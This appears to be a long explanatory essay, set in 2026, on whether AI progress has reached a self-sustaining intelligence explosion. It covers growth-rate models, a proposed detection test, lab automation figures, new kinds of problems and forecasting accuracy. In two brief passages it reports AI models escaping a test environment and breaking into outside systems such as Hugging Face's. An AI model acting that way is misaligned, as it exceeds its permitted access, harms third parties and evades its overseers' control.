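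Tadepalli's figure, for example, comes from comparing two growth rates. AI models have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while research staff at the leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4 each year. Dividing the first rate by the second, with both measured in doublings per year, gives 1.07. A small error in either rate could push the result below 1.

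Tadepalli also argues that a runaway requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, as well as to become more efficient. If AI becomes more efficient only at tasks it can already do, people become the bottleneck, as in the coding example. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more work and gains no extra researchers. Both kinds of return therefore have to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for the takeover of human tasks at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency looks like the tighter constraint.

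That 3.45 may be too high. It relies on METR's time horizons and assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. On this assumption, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 percent of the work that only people can do. But messiness also makes tasks harder for AI. If research contains many short but messy tasks, people will remain a bottleneck for longer than one would predict from the horizons.

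When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range for each input, 49 percent of the draws led to an explosion. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty, so measuring that rate better would be the most useful next step.

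### Chips, data and time

Tadepalli's model covers the computing power that automated researchers run on, but not the computing power they need for experiments. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on experimental computing needs as mixed. According to the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if testing an idea takes proportionally more computing as the largest models grow. The limit is much looser if researchers can use tests on small models to predict what will work on large ones, which they already do to some extent.

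Training also takes time. A large training run can last three months or more, and a laboratory that had to finish one before starting the next could produce at most four generations of models a year, however clever its researchers were. Each generation could still be a bigger improvement than the last, but the generations would not keep coming faster. Laboratories can partly avoid this delay by training an existing model further, though nobody knows how far that can go.

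Data may also run short. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed, and the same is true of much AI research. For other work, AI depends more on records of how people do it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which automated work produces the data that makes further automation possible. With a fixed amount of machinery, automation can be fast at first but always becomes slow, because the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. For example, if people did 20 percent of tasks in year 10, they might still do 10 percent in year 20 and 5 percent in year 40. Growth becomes explosive in the model only when the economy also keeps building more machines. The model describes a whole economy rather than a laboratory, but it shows that a process can sustain itself without producing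 explosive growth.

### Testing for a feedback exponent above 1

Estimates of r mostly concern what would happen if AI took over the research. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a two-part test for whether AI progress is already running away. Progress counts as an explosion only if it passes both parts.

The first part estimates the feedback exponent, p, over a moving window of time. Suppose an AI capability measure is at 100 and rising by 10 a year, and later reaches 200. If it is then rising by 20 a year, its growth is proportional to its size and p is 1. If it is rising by 28 a year, p is about 1.5. With many measurements, the analyst plots the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of the level, and p is the slope of the line. This is evidence of a runaway only if p exceeds 1 by more than the margin of error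 and keeps doing so as the window moves forward.

The second part checks whether physical limits are holding progress back. Electrical power, memory and data-transfer speed each limit how fast a system can improve, and the lowest limit determines the maximum rate. If that limit is already constraining progress, a high p in the recent past is a poor guide to the future. Jafari and colleagues conclude that capability cannot reach infinity in finite time if p is at most 1 and the limits hold.

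The test would need regular records of power use, temperature, computing speed, memory and network capacity, and the amount of distinct training data. It would also need scores from a fixed set of tests, run the same way each time. Jafari and colleagues want the records to include failed training runs and retired equipment, because leaving these out would make progress look smoother than it was. Outsiders can estimate some of these figures, but AI companies hold most of the records.

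Even with the records, the test has trouble detecting a mild explosion. Suppose the logarithm of the improvement rate scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the logarithm of capability varies by 0.5 over the window. By Jafari and colleagues' formula, nine independent measurements can detect a p of 1.5 four times out of five, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a p of 1.2 takes 56, and no company releases that many leading models in a few years. If r is 1.2, p is slightly below 1.2, so detection takes even more measurements.

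Jafari and colleagues also wrongly claim that the estimate of p doesn't depend on how people scale the test scores. In the example above, a measure that rises by 10 a year at 100 and by 20 at 200 has a p of 1. If someone adds 100 points to every score, it rises by 10 a year at 200 and by 20 at 300, and p becomes 1.7. So the test works only on a quantity with a natural zero. The amount of computing needed to reach a fixed score would be a much better choice than an index such as Epoch's.

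A p above 1 could also have nothing to do with AI doing research. If investors increased their funding of the laboratories at an accelerating rate, progress might accelerate too, even if people did all the research. To rule this out, somebody would have to know how each company divides its research spending between staff, experiments and automated researchers. Companies currently choose what to publish, but Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report such figures.

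### The evidence of late 2026

The clearest evidence against self-sustaining improvement comes from Google. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components of the research while humans remain involved. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment rather than to self-improvement.

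We would expect this from the bottleneck example, since a company can automate coding without making research much faster if people still have to steer most of the changes. Google also had some commercial reason to report an acceleration if it had found one, which makes its denial more believable than Musk's and Altman's announcements. But the statement appeared in a safety report, where an acceleration would have raised awkward questions.

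A few weeks later the company's message seemed to change. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. He meant AI helping to build its successors, which automated coding already does. The two statements are compatible, because AI could contribute a great deal to each new model without making the whole process significantly faster, or the process could have sped up since October. Kavukcuoglu's remark is much weaker evidence of a runaway than the phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggests.

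Anthropic appears to be further along. Chan and colleagues cite company figures showing that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic calculated that share by sorting its work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time it took, and rating how far AI had automated it. Google's 88 percent is a share of code changes, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

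If AI did that 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times faster. With Tadepalli's elasticity, it would go about 2.2 times faster. AI also helps with the other 74 percent, so the true speedup could be higher. Anthropic's models could therefore have been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR found, without any runaway. A rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months is still remarkable, and if it continues, people may soon stop being the main bottleneck at Anthropic.

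Bostrom calls the present stage "first stirrings", which seems about right. Automated coding has arrived, and at Anthropic automated research has begun. But AI still can't do all of the work. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September that productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it.

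Runaway improvement that had only just begun might not show up in the evidence. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so research could speed up for months without outsiders noticing. But the runaway could not stay hidden for long unless the company stopped releasing products, because each new generation of models would exceed the old trend by more than the previous one did.

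### Frozen models

Some critics think this misses the point, because today's AI cannot improve itself at all. In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) point out that a model's internal settings are fixed by the time anyone uses it. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The OpenAI models learned nothing from the experience. Making a model smarter takes another training run, with new data, thousands of chips and a great deal of energy.

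These facts don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Good's machine designs its successor, so it doesn't need to change itself. A laboratory could run a frozen model as a researcher, use its discoveries to train a better model, then freeze that model and use it the same way. Each model would be better than the last, even though none would learn anything while in use. Freezing adds a delay, because the laboratory has to train each new model before using it.

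Riemer and Peter accept that models help to generate training data and write code for their own systems, but they reply that all such improvements still happen inside a loop that people start. How much this matters depends on how much the people do. An hour spent approving each training run barely lengthens a three-month cycle, but if people have to choose the experiments, correct the code and select the data, they set the pace. Google's 88 percent suggests that they still do a lot of this work. Riemer and Peter are therefore probably right that no runaway is under way, but the reason is that people still do so much of the research, and that could change even if models never learn while they run.

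That people start the loop would matter more on a definition like Jackson's, which requires a loss of human control.

### Flint, compilers and AI

Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, objects that the loop is not new. He told Live Science that people have used tools to make better ones since "the flint and iron age", and that computing has had its own examples since the first compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a machine can run. Programmers have long used compilers to build better compilers, and engineers use computers to design faster chips, but none of this has set off an explosion.

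Experts disagree about whether AI is any different. Toner, Beers and colleagues, in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop about automating AI research. Some observers expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see AI as a mundane extension of the software researchers already use.

Crowcroft's examples show that a feedback loop is not enough for a Singularity. Anyone who says that one has begun because AI helps to build AI would also have to explain why compilers didn't begin one. The bottleneck example suggests an explanation. A compiler speeds up only one part of a programmer's work, so however good compilers get, the programmer's own thinking limits the pace. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ because it can replace people at a growing share of the work, including choosing what to try next. Each improvement would then speed up more of the research than the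 one before.

Crowcroft partly accepts this. He told Live Science that the point at which AI improves mainly because people use AI "to code and optimize itself" is "certainly a thing slowly arriving". His description fits automated coding better than automated research, and a runaway would also need r to be above 1. People have used tools to make tools for thousands of years without a runaway, which is some evidence that r won't be above 1. But people did most of the work in all of those loops, so they are weak evidence about a loop in which people do almost none.

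## New kinds of problems

Solutions tend to create new problems, so the existence of unsolved problems is almost no evidence about whether a Singularity has occurred. The kinds of new problems might be better evidence. One proposal is therefore to look for problems that did not exist before the supposed transition, or that nobody could have stated before it. If Yudkowsky is right that greater minds find more to puzzle over, a Singularity should produce many such problems.

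But something new goes wrong every day, so the proposal needs a stricter idea of novelty.

### Three grades of novelty

An enlarged problem is an old one that has become bigger or more common. Junk email is an example, since people received unwanted letters and handbills long before they had computers.

An unprecedented problem has not occurred before, although people in earlier times could have understood a description of it. For example, dead satellites now threaten to collide with working ones. Isaac Newton never faced this problem, but he would have easily understood an explanation of it, because he had worked out that a cannonball fired fast enough would circle the Earth.

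An unaskable problem is one that earlier people lacked the concepts to pose. For example, governments have to decide who may broadcast on which radio frequency. Nobody in 1700 could have debated that, because nobody knew radio waves existed.

We can grade a problem by imagining that a well-informed person from before the transition reads a one-page description of it in words she already knows. If she has seen such a thing before, the problem is enlarged. If she understands it but has never seen it, the problem is unprecedented. If she would first have to learn a new concept, the problem is unaskable. The line between unprecedented and unaskable is blurred, because a good analogy can convey a lot. For example, someone from 1700 could picture radio stations as people shouting in the same room. A fair grader would also ask whether she could tell a good solution from a bad one.

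### Farming, industry and the bomb

Past transitions show how many new kinds of problems to expect without superhuman minds. Foragers who moved camp every few weeks could keep little more than they could carry. Farming let people store wealth such as grain, which thieves could steal, rulers could tax, and children could quarrel over inheriting. Farming also brought crowd diseases such as measles. Measles leaves its survivors immune, so it soon dies out in a small band. It persists only where several hundred thousand people live in contact and enough babies are born to supply new hosts.

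Industry made urban pollution much worse, but Londoners had complained about coal smoke since the thirteenth century. Mass unemployment was closer to a new problem. Peasants went hungry when harvests failed, but a mill worker could lose her job even in a year of good harvests because customers on another continent had stopped buying cloth. The English word "unemployment" came into common use only in the late nineteenth century.

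Threatening to retaliate is as old as war, but nuclear weapons created a new form of deterrence, in which two countries could each destroy the other even after being attacked. Missile defence could then be dangerous, because if one side was about to finish a system that worked, the other might attack while it still could. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, an agreement that would have seemed irrational to a general in 1900.

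Farming, industry and nuclear weapons all brought new kinds of problems. Economists who look for breaks in growth could count farming and industry as singularities, but not nuclear weapons, which had no comparable effect on growth. None of the three was a Singularity by Vinge's definition, so new kinds of problems alone are weak evidence of one.

The more unprecedented or unaskable problems appear, the better the evidence for a Singularity. Suppose that ordinary progress brings one such problem a decade on average, a Singularity brings ten, and the problems arise independently.

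| New kinds of problems in a decade | Chance without a Singularity | Chance with one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| At least 3 | 8% | 99.7% | 12 |
| At least 5 | 0.4% | 97% | 265 |

The rates are invented, and the assumption of independence is false. Fallout, proliferation and the risk of accidental launch, for example, all came from the invention of nuclear weapons, so counting each separately would greatly overstate the evidence. It therefore matters whether the new problems appear in unrelated parts of life, as well as how quickly they arrive and how far they exceed earlier people's concepts.

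| Transition | Breadth | Speed | A problem earlier people would have struggled to grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Almost all of life | Thousands of years | Interest on a debt of grain |
| Industry | Most of life | About a century | Unemployment in a year of good harvests |
| Nuclear weapons | Mainly war and diplomacy | A decade or two | A shield that makes war more likely |

A Singularity ought to be as broad as farming and at least as fast as nuclear weapons. No past transition has been both.

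### The grand challenges

The most detailed forecast of such a period is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

To show what this might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

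People would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Speed is therefore best measured against the time people need to respond. The agreement on missile defences came 27 years after the first atomic bomb. At the accelerated pace, negotiators would have had less than three years, and many other new problems to deal with at the same time.

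MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these problems "grand challenges", meaning developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. They sort them into ten groups, including one for opportunities such as shared abundance.

Some new problems would be larger versions of old ones. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, and a much larger industrial base could multiply nuclear arsenals again. Others would be unprecedented. Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers and officials who might desert, but a ruler with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would not need them. Countries might also race to claim other star systems, which early settlers could perhaps hold indefinitely.

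The questions about digital minds come closest to being unaskable. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what counts as death for a being that can branch into several copies and be restored from storage, and how much weight thousands of nearly identical copies should get. If every copy had a vote, power would go to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. A single mind that doubled its number of copies every day would outvote all 8.3 billion humans on the 33rd day.

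Even these questions have a history. In 1775 the philosopher Thomas Reid asked whether two or three intelligent beings formed out of his brain would all be him, though he did not face the practical problem of holding an election in which such beings could vote.

No such list can include a problem that was unaskable when the list was written, because any problem MacAskill and Moorhouse could describe in 2025 was one people could already pose. Their last group, "unknown unknowns", comes closest. There they suggest that most future technologies may be ones nobody has yet imagined, and that new concepts are even harder to predict. They wrote the list to help people prepare, and they expect many grand challenges to arise even without an intelligence explosion, so seeing one item come true would be only weak evidence that an explosion was under way.

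### Minds that grow and merge

Even in the best future Vinge could imagine, where minds live and grow almost forever, it is unclear whether a mind would remain the same person as it grew.

Suppose that a mind's store of memories doubles every century. After a thousand years, its original memories make up about a thousandth of the total. Vinge wrote that the later being would be everything the original was, "but vastly more". That doesn't establish that the two are the same being, because a city may contain every house of the village it grew from and still not be a village. But adults remember almost nothing of being two years old, and nobody concludes that the toddler was someone else. Growth alone therefore raises the old puzzle of personal identity on a larger scale. The puzzle would become a practical problem if the thousand-year-old mind still owed money or was serving a life sentence.

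Vinge expected superhuman minds to communicate much faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the task. If two of them merged, committed fraud and then separated, a court would have to decide how many defendants there were. Vinge thought that our ideas of good and evil assume "isolated, immutable minds" with only limited connections between them. He wondered whether there might be rules for distinguishing self from others based on the bandwidth of the connection, the amount of information it can carry each second.

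A lawyer in 1800 could have argued about whether an old man was the same person as the youth who signed a contract, but he would have had to learn some information theory before he could argue about Vinge's rule. If courts ever had to apply such a rule to real minds, it would be hard to deny that a Singularity of Vinge's kind had occurred.

### An endless series of challenges

A continual supply of new problems might instead suggest that there will be no Singularity. Logan Zoellner's *The Anti-Singularity*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, presents a future "filled with an endless series of new and unique challenges" as the alternative to a Singularity.

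Zoellner takes the Singularity to mean a single AI that can solve any conceivable problem, which is close to the technical version of the solved-problems test. The anti-Singularity is what would happen if general intelligence did not exist and every kind of problem had to be solved separately by trial and error. One of Zoellner's models is biology. Evolution built living things by accumulating whatever worked, so a discovery about one part of biology rarely carries over to another. Companies still spend a billion dollars on drug trials that fail.

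The other model comes from Stephen Wolfram's work on simple programs. In Wolfram's Rule 30, each cell in a row turns black or white according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The pattern is so irregular that the practical way to learn what it will do is to run it. If much of the world is like this, AI would still be powerful, because it could try millions of possibilities while a person tried one. But people would end up tending many specialised AIs, like gardeners, and investigating when one went wrong.

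One commenter on the post asked why people would be the gardeners. Humans study both biology and discrete mathematics "without having separate bio-humans and math-humans", so a general AI could presumably run the trials and build the specialised tools itself. In Zoellner's own opening example, an AI had written a program to play the video game Doom. Someone replied in the thread that an AI bureaucracy would be as confused and error-prone as a human one, and less efficient than a swarm of simple agents trading information.

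The commenter has the better argument. A problem without shortcuts slows down people and machines alike, so it gives people no advantage. New problems could therefore keep appearing whether or not a Singularity has occurred, and the difference is whether people or machines deal with them.

Zoellner asked readers for measurements that could distinguish the two in advance. One would be to record, for each new kind of problem, whether a general system solved it or people had to build and supervise a separate tool. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. GPT-6 Astra does research mathematics and learns unfamiliar games, which is evidence against the view that general intelligence doesn't exist, but people still handle most messy problems.

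### Candidates from 2026

AI models entered real outside systems during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says these incidents led to renewed calls for curbs on AI. The problem counts as unprecedented, though anyone who remembered the runaway computer worm of 1988 could have understood it.

Mathematicians face a different problem, which Tao (2026) calls "proof indigestion" in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: a proof is found, verified, explained clearly, absorbed by other mathematicians, and eventually included in textbooks in its best form. AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages, but the later ones depend on people, so verified proofs accumulate faster than people can explain and absorb them. In August Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain.

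Three months later they had one, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof. But McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) reports that nobody has read it through, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". According to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a written version would take about 60,000 pages, which is more than eight years of reading at 20 pages a day.

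Some of that length may be unnecessary. Mathematicians shorten their work by proving a lemma once and reusing it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much of this possible shortening different proofs achieve. AI-written proofs achieved 31 percent, compared with 73 percent in Mathlib, a large library of human mathematics written in Lean. Among proofs that call no automated tools, the figures were 55 and 86 percent. Better-written AI proofs could reduce the backlog, although people would still have to read them.

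The problem that AI poses for mathematicians has already changed once this year. In March, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* described the danger that subtly wrong proofs would overwhelm reviewers. By November, Lean could catch those errors, and mathematicians were struggling with correct proofs instead.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. By their definition, the Riemann hypothesis has a certificate but no proof. If mathematicians needed a new concept for a certified truth that nobody understands, the problem might count as unaskable. But philosophers and mathematicians had much the same argument after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem by checking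 more cases than anyone could check by hand. Tao also points out that long, specialised proofs and overworked referees predate modern AI. So proof indigestion is an enlarged problem rather than an unaskable one, though it is very large.

The gap between the mathematics that exists and the mathematics people understand could still become unprecedented. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers fears that within a decade or two there could be an enormous mathematical literature that no human community truly understands.

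The cryptographic weaknesses announced on 5 December are harder to grade, because outsiders don't know what they are. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies consulted the US government about what to disclose and are withholding their methods. They had been more open about less dangerous findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, neither of which affected systems in use.

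The flaws "have always existed", according to the joint statement, and only the ability to find them is new. Keeping such a discovery secret isn't new either. In the 1970s IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, and kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency. Academic researchers published it around 1990. Such a secret may now last for much less time. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third laboratory with a similar model could probably do the same. The problem is larger than before, and there is less time to fix it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

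The last candidate is how people treat the machines. Business Standard reported in October that Anthropic would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

Rules against cruelty are old. Britain outlawed cruelty to cattle in 1822, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", includes a league that campaigns for the robots' freedom. The problem of evidence is new. A dog's yelp is a good sign of pain because nobody trained the dog to fake it or hide it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect commercial pressure to push AI both ways, since customers will want companions that seem to have feelings, while owners will find it convenient if their machines deny having any. A model's words could then be nearly worthless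 as evidence of what it feels. A rule against cruelty to AI would therefore address an unprecedented problem, but Čapek's audience could have understood the rule.

That makes two enlarged problems, two unprecedented ones and none that was unaskable. All four came to a head quickly, between July and December. But they are narrow, because they come from the same technology and concern computing, mathematics or the machines themselves. Nothing as new has yet arisen in family life, farming or government. So far, the pattern is more like the early years of nuclear weapons than like a century compressed into a decade. At the invented rates above, one new problem has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, and two with the same cause are only slightly stronger evidence.

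### Miscounted and invisible problems

Any such count depends on how people divide up the problems. Someone who wanted a higher total for 2026 could split the cruelty rule into separate problems of consent, copying, deletion and punishment. People could limit this by agreeing on headings beforehand and counting each at most once. They could start with MacAskill and Moorhouse's groups. Eight remain after leaving out abundance and the unknown unknowns, and even a generous grader would place the 2026 candidates under only three. The same grader should then apply the same headings to some ordinary decades. The comparison may still be fair if she is too generous, because she will be too generous to those decades as well.

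People also tend to exaggerate the novelty of their own time. Bauschard based his case for a Singularity largely on six days in November 2026, which included the Riemann proof, rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture and a new proposal about quantum gravity. He may be right that any of these would have led the news a few years earlier, but news coverage measures attention, and most of his examples are achievements rather than problems. In 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner already complained about a confusing and harmful abundance of books.

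As a safeguard, a sceptic can search for precedents before anyone assigns a grade, but a precedent should count only if it shares whatever makes the new problem hard. Without that requirement, a determined sceptic will always find one. Deterrence, for example, looks like an ordinary threat if you ignore how shields affect it. The 1822 law on cruelty to cattle fails the requirement for AI, because an AI may have been trained to produce signs of distress, and Parliament did not have to consider that possibility with cattle.

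A more serious difficulty is that humans might be unable to recognize the deepest new problems. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at a human insight. Presumably it wouldn't, and dogs are also unaware of human problems such as paying a mortgage. If superhuman minds had problems as far beyond us, nobody could put them on the list, and the marker would give a false negative. The absence of unaskable problems in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against a Singularity.

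New kinds of problems are still some evidence of a Singularity, even if people can't understand them, because people may see their effects. A dog doesn't understand mortgages, but it notices the removal van when its family can no longer pay. People might similarly notice machines devoting enormous resources to a question that no machine could explain to them. The Riemann proof is not an example, because mathematicians have understood the question since 1859 and lack only an answer they can read.

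## Loss of foresight, and whether people living through it could tell

Even if people couldn't understand the problems of superhuman minds, they might notice that their own forecasts had stopped working. Loss of foresight is a criterion in definitions based on prediction, like the one in Live Science.

### Vinge's wall

In 1993 Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". A writer who set a story fifty years ahead and assumed that computers would keep improving had to include minds far cleverer than her own, and she had no idea what they would do. Writers had once been able to place such minds millions of years in the future, but Vinge said that even a civilisation spread over a few planets now seemed too far ahead to foresee.

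A wall across the future can mean at least three things:

- Nobody can predict the details of what will happen.
- Forecasts fail more often than they used to.
- People could not understand the outcome even if somebody told them.

People have never been able to predict the details of the future. A well-informed person in 1900 might have expected better telephones, but not that people would use them to take photographs. Unpredicted details are certain with or without a Singularity, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they are not evidence either way.

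The claim about understanding is much stronger. In 2007 Vinge said that events after the Singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". More information would not help the flatworm, because it doesn't have the brain for opera. People might be in the same position, but it is hard to see how they could check. Someone who can't explain something doesn't know whether it is beyond human minds or only needs more work. Physicists, for example, took 46 years to explain superconductivity.

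That leaves the failure rate of forecasts, which people can measure because a forecast has a date and an outcome. Sam Altman seems to think foresight is in danger but not yet lost. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports on a 6 December podcast in which Altman said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. He wanted governments to limit how far AI gets ahead of people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

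### The foresight horizon

Beyond about two weeks, a detailed weather forecast for a particular day is no better than the average weather for that date in past years. We can define a foresight horizon for any subject as the longest time ahead at which forecasts still beat a simple baseline, such as that average. For technology, the baseline might be the assumption that nothing will change, or that the recent trend will continue.

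The sign to look for is a drop, across many subjects, in how far ahead experts can make useful forecasts, say from five years to one. A short horizon alone is not a sign of a Singularity. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of political and economic forecasts from experts in the late twentieth century, when nobody suspected a Singularity, and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead.

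The result of a foresight test depends heavily on the baseline. ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems and people on questions about real events, and for some questions it gives them the current price on a prediction market. By 11 August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of those with enough results would have done better by copying the price, and that none beat the price by more than luck could explain. Measured against the market, nobody in the contest showed any foresight of their own. The best of them would do well against a coin toss, which is a much easier baseline.

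The horizon also takes a long time to measure, since nobody can score a five-year forecast in less than five years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the contest's resolved questions mostly have the shortest horizons. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the limits of a contest that AI might win.) However, if the horizon shrank, it would become quicker to measure.

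Any acceleration in progress will shorten how far ahead people can foresee, even if they become no worse at forecasting. Suppose experts can reliably foresee the next three doublings in the length of tasks that AI can do. When each doubling took seven months, they could see 21 months ahead. With a doubling every 3.6 months, they can see about 11 months ahead.

### How badly people forecast AI

The best recent test of foresight is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI specialists came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

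| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
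| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open problem of the hardest kind in mathematics | About 2054 (over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | 2026 |

The revenue forecast was off by months, and the mathematics forecast by almost three decades. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

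Forecasts for FrontierMath, a math benchmark, give a rough idea of how far ahead people could predict AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a set of forecasts made about a year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Assuming no change from the starting score of 24 percent would have given an error of nearly 17 points. Forecasters also easily beat the no-change assumption on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, although they were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

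Todd's forecast of 32 percent, made in August 2025 for the end of 2026, was at least 62 points too low. Assuming no change from 24 percent would have been only slightly worse, at 70 points too low, and most forecasters had guessed lower than Todd. On this test, then, forecasts were excellent a year ahead and almost no use a few months beyond that. However, the forecasts came from two different groups, and mathematics is where AI has surprised people most.

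Extending the recent trend would have been a better baseline, and it would have beaten many of the experts. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and Todd says his forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one, while AI stayed on the new one. These misses hardly suggest that the future had become unpredictable, since forecasters can lose to a simple baseline not only when events become chaotic but also when they become so regular that a straight line is hard to beat.

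### Bias or blindness

People have lost foresight only if their forecasts still have large errors after they have corrected for bias. Forecasts that are consistently too slow can be corrected, just as the owner of a bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too little can add two kilos. No correction will help if the scale is sometimes ten kilos too low and sometimes ten too high.

Much of the error that Todd found looks correctable. Todd had given too much weight to the old trend and had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. With steady progress, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, so a test on which AI barely scores may be only a few steps from being easy. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which reports on a monthly forecasting panel,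 says that experts and superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

The number of misses also exaggerates the failure. If ten forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too fast or too slow, the chance of all ten being too slow would be about 1 in 1,000. But forecasts about benchmarks, task lengths and revenue all depended on whether AI would keep improving at its new pace. Anyone who got that wrong would get most of the forecasts wrong, so the misses may amount to little more than one mistake.

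The bias hasn't always been in the same direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Correcting for that in 2022 would have made the later errors worse.

Some forecasters still expect progress to come faster than it does. The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 that described a takeoff to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that their measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July. That is a good result for such a detailed forecast. But with enough scenarios in circulation, one will turn out roughly right by luck, so the result doesn't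 show that anyone who looked carefully could have foreseen the future.

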